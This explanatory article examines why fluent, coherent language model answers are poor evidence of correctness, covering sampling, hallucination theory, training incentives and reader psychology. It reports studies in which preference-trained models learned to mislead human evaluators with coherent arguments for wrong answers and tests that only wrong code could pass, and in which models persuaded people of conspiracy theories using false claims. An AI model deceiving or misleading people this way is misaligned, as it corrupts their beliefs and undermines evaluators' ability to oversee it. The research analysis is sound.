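# Fluency and coherence as poor proxies for correctness in language model outputs, and the audits that test them

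## What fluency, coherence, consistency, faithfulness and correctness mean

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write code and get health advice. The answers almost always read well, and many of them are right. But a model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so researchers who evaluate models distinguish several properties of an answer. Fluency and coherence are qualities of the writing itself, while correctness depends on whether what it says about the world is true. Consistency and faithfulness depend on how an answer compares with another answer, a source document, or the process that produced it.

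### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8 percent to "participants", 6 percent to "women" and 5 percent to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

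The pick is usually a random draw from these probabilities. Researchers call this sampling, and it is why the same question can yield different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the top tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a vocabulary of only three words. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the probabilities come to 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Out of a thousand draws, roughly 659 would give "cat" and 99 would give "car". Halving the temperature lifts "cat" to about 0.86, and doubling it lowers "cat" to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow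 from its own scores.)

Models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where they always take the most likely token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The completions differed because the server processes requests in batches. Batch size varies with traffic, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 completions were identical. Both birthplaces are true, so answers can differ in wording without differing in correctness.

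No step in this loop checks the sentence against the facts. A model with a search tool can add a web page to its prompt, which gives it better information, but it still generates the answer from that page one token at a time.

A language model's probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives two coherent sentences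 with Bush's name and his dates in office.

In those later stages, developers fine-tune the model on sample dialogues and then on human preferences. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that a program can verify. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style. People sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among common errors in preference data, so training can improve the writing more than it improves the accuracy of the claims.

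### One question about a dose, answered several ways

Imagine a painkiller, dorvanol (no such drug exists), that comes in 200 mg tablets. The safe dose for an adult is one tablet every eight hours, so 600 mg a day. Someone asks a chatbot how much an adult can take, and gets four sentences back:

> Adults can take two 200 mg tablets of dorvanol every eight hours. That comes to six tablets, or 1,200 mg, over a full day. Taking each dose with food lowers the risk of stomach upset. If the pain lasts longer than three days, speak to a pharmacist.

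*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) collects definitions like those raters use. In most of them, fluency means that individual sentences are grammatical and easy to read, and coherence means that the sentences connect logically and make sense as a whole. The dorvanol answer meets both definitions, and even its arithmetic works, but it doubles the safe dose. Neither definition includes correctness, which is whether the claims are true or the solution solves the problem, so a rater who applied both perfectly would have no reason to mark this answer down.

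The same rater would be hard on this one:

> Dorvanol for adult is one tablet each eight hour. Three tablet in day is most, 600 mg. With food is better taking. Pain more than three day, pharmacist must ask.

It is clumsily worded but correct, and a patient who followed it would be safe. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) similarly distinguish outputs that fail as language, because they are ungrammatical or incoherent, from outputs that are factually incorrect.

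Text can also be fluent without being coherent. Take the answer "Adults can take one 200 mg tablet every eight hours. The daily total is therefore 1,200 mg." Both sentences are well formed, but the second contradicts the first. A careful reader can catch that without knowing anything about the drug, which makes coherence a somewhat better guide to correctness than fluency. But checking coherence only exposes mistakes that create a contradiction, so it would miss the errors in the first answer, where the wrong dose and the wrong total agree with each other.

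An answer is faithful to a source document if the document supports every claim in it. Suppose the user pastes in a dorvanol leaflet that misprints the manufacturer's "one tablet" as "two tablets" but gives the correct advice about food and pharmacists. The first answer, unchanged, would be faithful to this leaflet but still wrong. With a correct leaflet, the same answer would be both unfaithful and wrong. Faithfulness therefore depends on both the answer and the document, and it is evidence of correctness only as far as the document is right. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an ordinary faithfulness failure, in which an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the FDA rejected it.

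Evaluators often make this comparison by testing for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "One 200 mg tablet every eight hours, at most three a day" entails "no more than 600 mg a day". It contradicts "1,200 mg a day" and leaves open whether to take the tablets with food. Trained classifiers estimate whether one passage entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

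Consistency broadly means that a model's separate answers to the same or related questions agree. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition. Some of the studies test logical relations (a model that affirms a statement should deny its negation), while others test whether questions with the same meaning get the same answer.

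Consistent answers can still be wrong, as Novikova and colleagues point out. Someone could ask about dorvanol ten times and get the two-tablet answer every time. A wrong answer that recurs across samples, wordings or models is a shared error, and repeating the question will not expose it. Real models make both scattered and repeated errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, but a reader would have had reason to doubt the answers from their disagreement alone. They also asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it returned 2 or 3. There is one D, so a majority vote would have been wrong whichever answer won.

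An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Say the user had added "my brother thinks it's two tablets", and the model answered "two tablets, because adults clear the drug quickly". If the model gave that answer because of the brother's remark and not because of the pharmacology, its explanation is unfaithful. Novikova and colleagues, drawing on work by Parcalabescu and Frank, distinguish faithfulness from the stability of explanations across similar questions. A model could say every time that adults clear the drug quickly, even if that was never the reason for its answer.

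### Hallucination, model judges and calibration

The usual word for an answer like the two-tablet one is hallucination, a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, defines it as output that seems credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided. This definition compares the output with both the facts and the context, and the two comparisons give different results when the leaflet is misprinted. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) treat every hallucination as a mismatch with some reference "world", and they want each evaluation to specify which world it assumes. The two-tablet answer is then a hallucination if the reference is the pharmacology, but not if it is the misprinted leaflet.

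The term "hallucination" is disputed. Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" all fail to explain chatbots' factual mistakes. They attribute these mistakes to a system designed to work most of the time, not to a fault in its hardware or software. Kalai and colleagues use the term but acknowledge that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. "Hallucination" is now in common use, and it does no harm as long as readers don't take it as an explanation of what causes the mistakes.

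Evaluators now often prompt a language model, called a model judge, to grade or compare outputs. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Model judges appeared in less than 1 percent of papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025, when 43 percent used human evaluation. Papers also often do not say what a score measures. In a sample of 50 papers with automatic metrics (formulas or programs that score a text, for instance by its overlap with a reference answer), only 21 to 36 percent of the mentions named the quality being measured. The two-tablet answer could receive a high score for general "quality", and readers would not know which property the score reflected.

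Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model labels a hundred answers about doses "90 percent sure", it is well calibrated at that level if ninety are right and overconfident if sixty are. Calibration describes the answers as a group, so even good calibration does not show which ten are wrong.

### What good prose leaves open

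Current models are often right. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent, so a reader who believed its answers to easy questions would usually be right.

The reader would owe that success to the model's accuracy, however, and not to any skill at telling good answers from bad. Fluency is informative only if wrong answers read worse than right ones. Take some invented figures: a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, 99 percent of its right answers read well, and so do 98 percent of its wrong ones. The probability that a well-written answer is right is then

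(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.901

The reader could already assume a 90 percent chance that an answer was correct before looking at the prose, and good writing raises that by a tenth of a percentage point. If only 30 percent of the wrong answers read well, the same calculation would give about 97 percent, and fluency would be useful evidence of correctness.

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis sounds. He also argues that a model cannot represent truth. That is probably too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations carry signals that predict factual accuracy. But the person reading about dorvanol cannot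 see those activations and has to make a decision about a tablet from four well-written sentences.

Before believing an answer, someone has to check more than how it reads. An audit does this for a whole system. An evaluator sets the standard in advance, tests the system's answers against it, and reports the procedure along with the results.

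## Why training makes wrong answers read as well as right ones

Pretraining, the first stage of training, does not reward a model for truth. At each point in the training text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss on a token is 0.11 if p was 90 percent and 4.61 if p was 1 percent.

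The same training loss covers spelling, grammar, tone and facts, but the training text contains very different amounts of evidence about each. Nearly every English document shows how verbs agree with their subjects, and thousands of leaflets show how dosing advice sounds, but a private person's birthday may appear in only one obituary. A model can therefore learn to write a fluent sentence about a birthday without any basis for the date.

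### Facts that appear once or never

Kalai and colleagues turned this difference into a theorem by linking two tasks, generating statements and classifying them as valid or invalid. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Then use the language model as a classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and reject it otherwise. If this classifier gets a share c of the test wrong, the text that the model generates contains errors at a rate of at least

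2c − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose someone's birthday never appeared in the training text. No pattern connects names to dates, so assume the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate c is 1/2. No statement passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A random guess among 365 dates is also wrong 99.7 percent of the time. For spelling, a classifier easily learns to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so c is close to zero and the theorem doesn't imply that the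 model will make errors.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text using a method from Alan Turing, which takes the chance that the next item will be new to be roughly the share of items so far that occurred exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthday the text does not give. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate how many are missing.

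The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, which favors the model. The result about facts seen only once also assumes that each fact is arbitrary and has one correct answer, written in one way. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not match training text in which people state birthdays, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A program that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

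The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the theory extends, a fact is any statement that the document distribution can produce. Under this definition, which is closer to faithfulness to a source than to correctness, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it generates statements absent from Wikipedia.

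Facts that appear only once in the training data don't account for every mistake. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in Nature, discusses invented references to books and articles. Publications are usually mentioned in many places, from reference lists to personal web pages, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often made them up. The paper suggests that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. Poor representation also explains why models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

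### Errors in the training text

Real training text contains many mistakes, and some are much easier to learn than others. Krestnikov (2026, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts, the errors were random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so style did not distinguish them.

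Krestnikov used two measures, pair accuracy and aggregate share. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the model assigns a higher per-token probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. This measure overstates the model's preference for correct solutions when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives 50 percent of its probability to the correct solution and 5 percent to each of ten wrong ones. It would favor the correct solution in every pairwise comparison, although it is no more likely to produce a correct solution than a wrong one. Aggregate share divides the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. The same model would score 50 percent on this measure.

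| Errors in training | Parameters | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| Random | 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |
| Random | 418 million | 87.3% | 56.3% |
| One false rule | 418 million | 49.4% | 49.7% |

(The 418-million-parameter models trained on a larger collection, in which each text was either correct or wrong.)

With random errors, the larger models favoured correct solutions by 6 to 9 points, rather than the 37 that pair accuracy suggests. Models as small as the smallest one tested assign a lot of probability to solutions that never occurred in training, so its 18.6 percent does not mean that it preferred wrong answers. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models in the main experiments showed no preference for correct solutions at any size, up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the false rule was four times as common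 as the correct one, the models favoured the false rule in 90 percent of pairs.

The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. It left the correct answer with 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper argued that models prefer truth because it compresses better. Krestnikov withdrew several of that version's claims after new controls failed to support them.

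These models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained mostly on artificial maths, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production systems. Large models are also trained on text in which a false claim may conflict with many true ones. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that prediction alone filters out a mistake that many documents repeat in the same form. If a hundred websites copied the misprinted dorvanol leaflet, a model could repeat the two-tablet dose in every sample.

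### Sample answers and human approval

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model can learn much of the style of such answers without the knowledge behind them. They fine-tuned open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

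After a 13-billion-parameter open model was trained to imitate ChatGPT, its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Its style, however, came close to matching ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used one 13 percent of the time before the training and 81 percent after. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list in 83 percent of those cases. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of the model's outputs to have an authoritative tone before the training and 98 percent after.

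Imitation can raise factual scores when the examples target them. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the same model scored 27. Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has. If so, training it on answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess. Their models are now very old, and larger base models did better even in their own tests, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment shows that a model's style can improve while its knowledge gets worse during the same training run.

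Developers then train the language model on human preferences. Ratings are too expensive to collect at every step, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of, and optimise the language model to score well on those predictions. If raters sometimes approve persuasive wrong answers, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program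 was correct and could run their own tests on it.

After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. On items that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators became much more likely to accept the wrong answer. Their acceptance rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in reading, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent in programming. Before training, an argument might start out defending answer A and end up defending B, which readers noticed. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and sometimes included invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

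The cause of these results is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the study's code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could only score how an argument sounded. When they reran one version of the reading task with a newer model, full passages for both it and the reward model, and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, along with the reward. The original authors replied that they had limited the information by design, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

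The rerun did not repeat the human study, and it left out the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after approval training, which shows that such training can make errors more convincing. Their study can't show how often ordinary training does this. The two sets of results are consistent if training makes errors more convincing mainly when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. In support of this explanation, the models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

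### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even a scoring system that checks every answer for correctness can encourage confident errors. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so it never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

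Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for errors. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A guess that is 60 percent likely to be right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better answer. At 80 percent the guess expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and is worth making. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

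Kalai and colleagues also propose that the question state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. For the Nature version, they tested this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 percent. Judging by its scores with a one-point penalty, wrong answers fell further, from 28 to 9 percent of all questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank the safer system lower. With the penalty in the question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a system that never answered.

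Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, methods and models. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that a score does not change a model by itself, and it is hard to measure how much these choices have shaped any particular model. The effect is much easier to see in reinforcement learning, where the score is the training signal.

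### Training that rewards "I don't know"

A common form of reinforcement learning draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group with one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average, so training does not favor "I don't know" over the wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, this right-or-wrong reward soon reduced abstention to nearly zero. Scoring abstentions 0 and errors −1 kept the model abstaining.

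Other work also finds fewer confident errors, but with lower accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded small models for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. At the highest reward reported for Qwen-3-4B, the model abstained on 41.0 percent of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, with some loss of accuracy. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model hardly ever produced an "I don't know" for the training to reinforce. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) had more success with short open questions by checking outputs against retrieved documents. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in one test and 27.5 percent in another, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms.

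The reward is easy to get wrong. In the medical experiment, a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question at the reward that worked for Qwen. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores above average. The model shifts towards abstaining before it has found many correct answers, and once every response in a group is an abstention, the scores are identical and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its fix resembles a method that rewards correct answers and separately scores the model's stated confidence.

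Commercial models show both the progress and its limits. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, though its accuracy was slightly lower. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, showed the opposite pattern on a different test. According to the website Live in the Future, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a record accuracy of 57 percent and a "hallucination rate" of 86 percent. Because the two figures add up to more than 100, the second must be a share of the questions that the model did not get right. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to about 37 percent of all questions when it could have said that it did not know.

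## Why readers take fluent answers to be true

People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. It is part of the reader's experience, and the fluency of the text is only one of its causes. A grammatical sentence is hard to read in pale yellow type, and a clumsy one gets easier by the third reading.

### Repetition, colour and the feeling of truth

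The best-known example is the illusory truth effect, which psychologists first described in 1977. People rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. A common explanation is that a second reading takes less effort, and readers treat that ease as a sign of truth. But repetition also makes a statement familiar, so a reader might half remember it and assume it came from a reliable source. In that case, ease would explain little of the effect.

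In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) made statements easier or harder to read by changing only the colour of the text. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students called the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

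The effect of the colours was small. Psychologists often divide the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings and call the result d. For the colours, d was 0.13. For repetition, a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and collaborators, covering 70 studies, found a d of 0.49. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 64 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for the colours is 54 percent.

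Even the small effect of colour is now in doubt. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, a 2025 preprint, reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When the researchers added earlier results to their own, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. There is good evidence that repetition makes claims seem true, but much weaker evidence that ease of reading alone does. None of these experiments varied the quality of the prose, so they can only suggest why people might believe a well-written chatbot answer, without establishing that they do.

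### A cue that works better for human writing

It is reasonable to take ease of processing as a sign of truth if the two usually go together. Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) proposes that people learn this link from experience. If so, different experience should undo it. In one experiment, a learning phase changed how fluency and truth were related, and participants' usual tendency to judge fluent statements true reversed. In another, a reversal learned from colour contrast carried over to statements that were easy to process because participants had seen them before.

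Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) also taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, but got a different result. Participants who learned this association from colour contrast did not apply it to repetition. The link between repetition and truth was also harder to reverse. Readers can apparently learn to distrust one kind of ease while still trusting another.

Polished writing has often been a fair sign that a human author knows the subject. Someone who writes a clear and specific paragraph about a painkiller has usually had to learn about it, and an editor or a pharmacist may have checked the text. Writers who don't know the subject tend to reveal this with a vague phrase or a wrong unit. Skilled fraudsters are among the exceptions, but it takes effort to write convincingly about something one doesn't understand.

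A language model can sound authoritative with no extra effort, since it can learn how dosing advice sounds without learning the right dose. A reader who has learned from human authors to trust this style will also trust it in a model's output, where it is much weaker evidence of correctness. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a conceptual framework for studying hallucinations, suggests that an authoritative style may invite trust or shallow processing.

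Readers may find it harder to adjust than the participants in the learning experiments, who had a learning phase designed to teach them the new pattern. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tablet may never find out that the answer was wrong.

### Eloquent, chatty and warm chatbots

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested the effect of fluency using chatbot dialogues about *The Lord of the Rings*. The dialogues were high or low in fluency, with or without hallucinations. The readers had all passed a quiz on the subject, so they had some chance of noticing mistakes. According to the university's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, readers rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

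Eloquence therefore raised the ratings enough to make up for errors. Readers may still have noticed the errors, and marked the eloquent chatbot down for them about as much as they marked the curt one down for its manner. Curtness is also partly a matter of length and tone, which may account for some of the difference.

Other experiments varied the tone of false claims. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a list, and the assistant replied with misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. One example was the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

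Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, people's assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A chatty style made people less likely to apply that assumption. This mechanism differs from processing fluency because it depends on what kind of thing the reader seems to be talking to. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or makes them trust all answers more.

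In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Online sources conflict on these questions. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many websites credit Asian elephants, which did so in a better-known study from 2006.

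Half of the design concerned warmth. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers after the chatbot had rewritten them with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The odds that a participant chose the chatbot's answer were about twice as high with the warm version when the answer was wrong (p = 0.03), and about 1.9 times as high when it was right (p = 0.057).

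The estimates for right and wrong answers are almost the same, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the one for wrong answers because only it is statistically significant (p < 0.05). A simpler reading is that warmth made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right when the chatbot was wrong. This is compatible with greater agreement, because each question had four options and a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

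### Longer explanations

An explanation gives readers more to check, so it should help them judge an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were hard for non-experts, and participants judging trivia answers were told not to look them up.

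Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

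A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in the answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when it came with a long one. They did not get better at spotting errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation.

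These results probably exaggerate how much people overestimate chatbots in daily use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Someone used to easier questions would reasonably expect better. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't affect the finding about length, because extra words raised readers' confidence without helping them tell which answers were right.

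### True arguments against false ones

True claims might still have an advantage in a longer conversation, because there is usually more good evidence for them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories as false, so when the model argued against a theory, its position was nearly always correct.

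The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be truthful, the false side moved people about as far as the true side, despite making many more false claims. In both experiments, participants also rated its arguments as stronger and said that it told them more they hadn't heard before. (The same paper has one pooled analysis in which the model arguing against the theories got the better ratings, and it does not reconcile the two.)

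Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a conversation that argued against it, and rose by no more than 8.8 points with any model after one that argued for it. People were apparently more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they would believe.

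Costello and colleagues did not vary fluency, so their results can't show how much of the persuasion came from good prose. They do show how little protection readers have when they are unsure about a subject and the model writes equally well on both sides. The researchers suggest that people persuaded by a stream of apparent facts can't check them during a conversation. Checking would not always help, because even when the model had to be truthful, it raised belief a little by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A reader could therefore verify every sentence and still reach a false conclusion.

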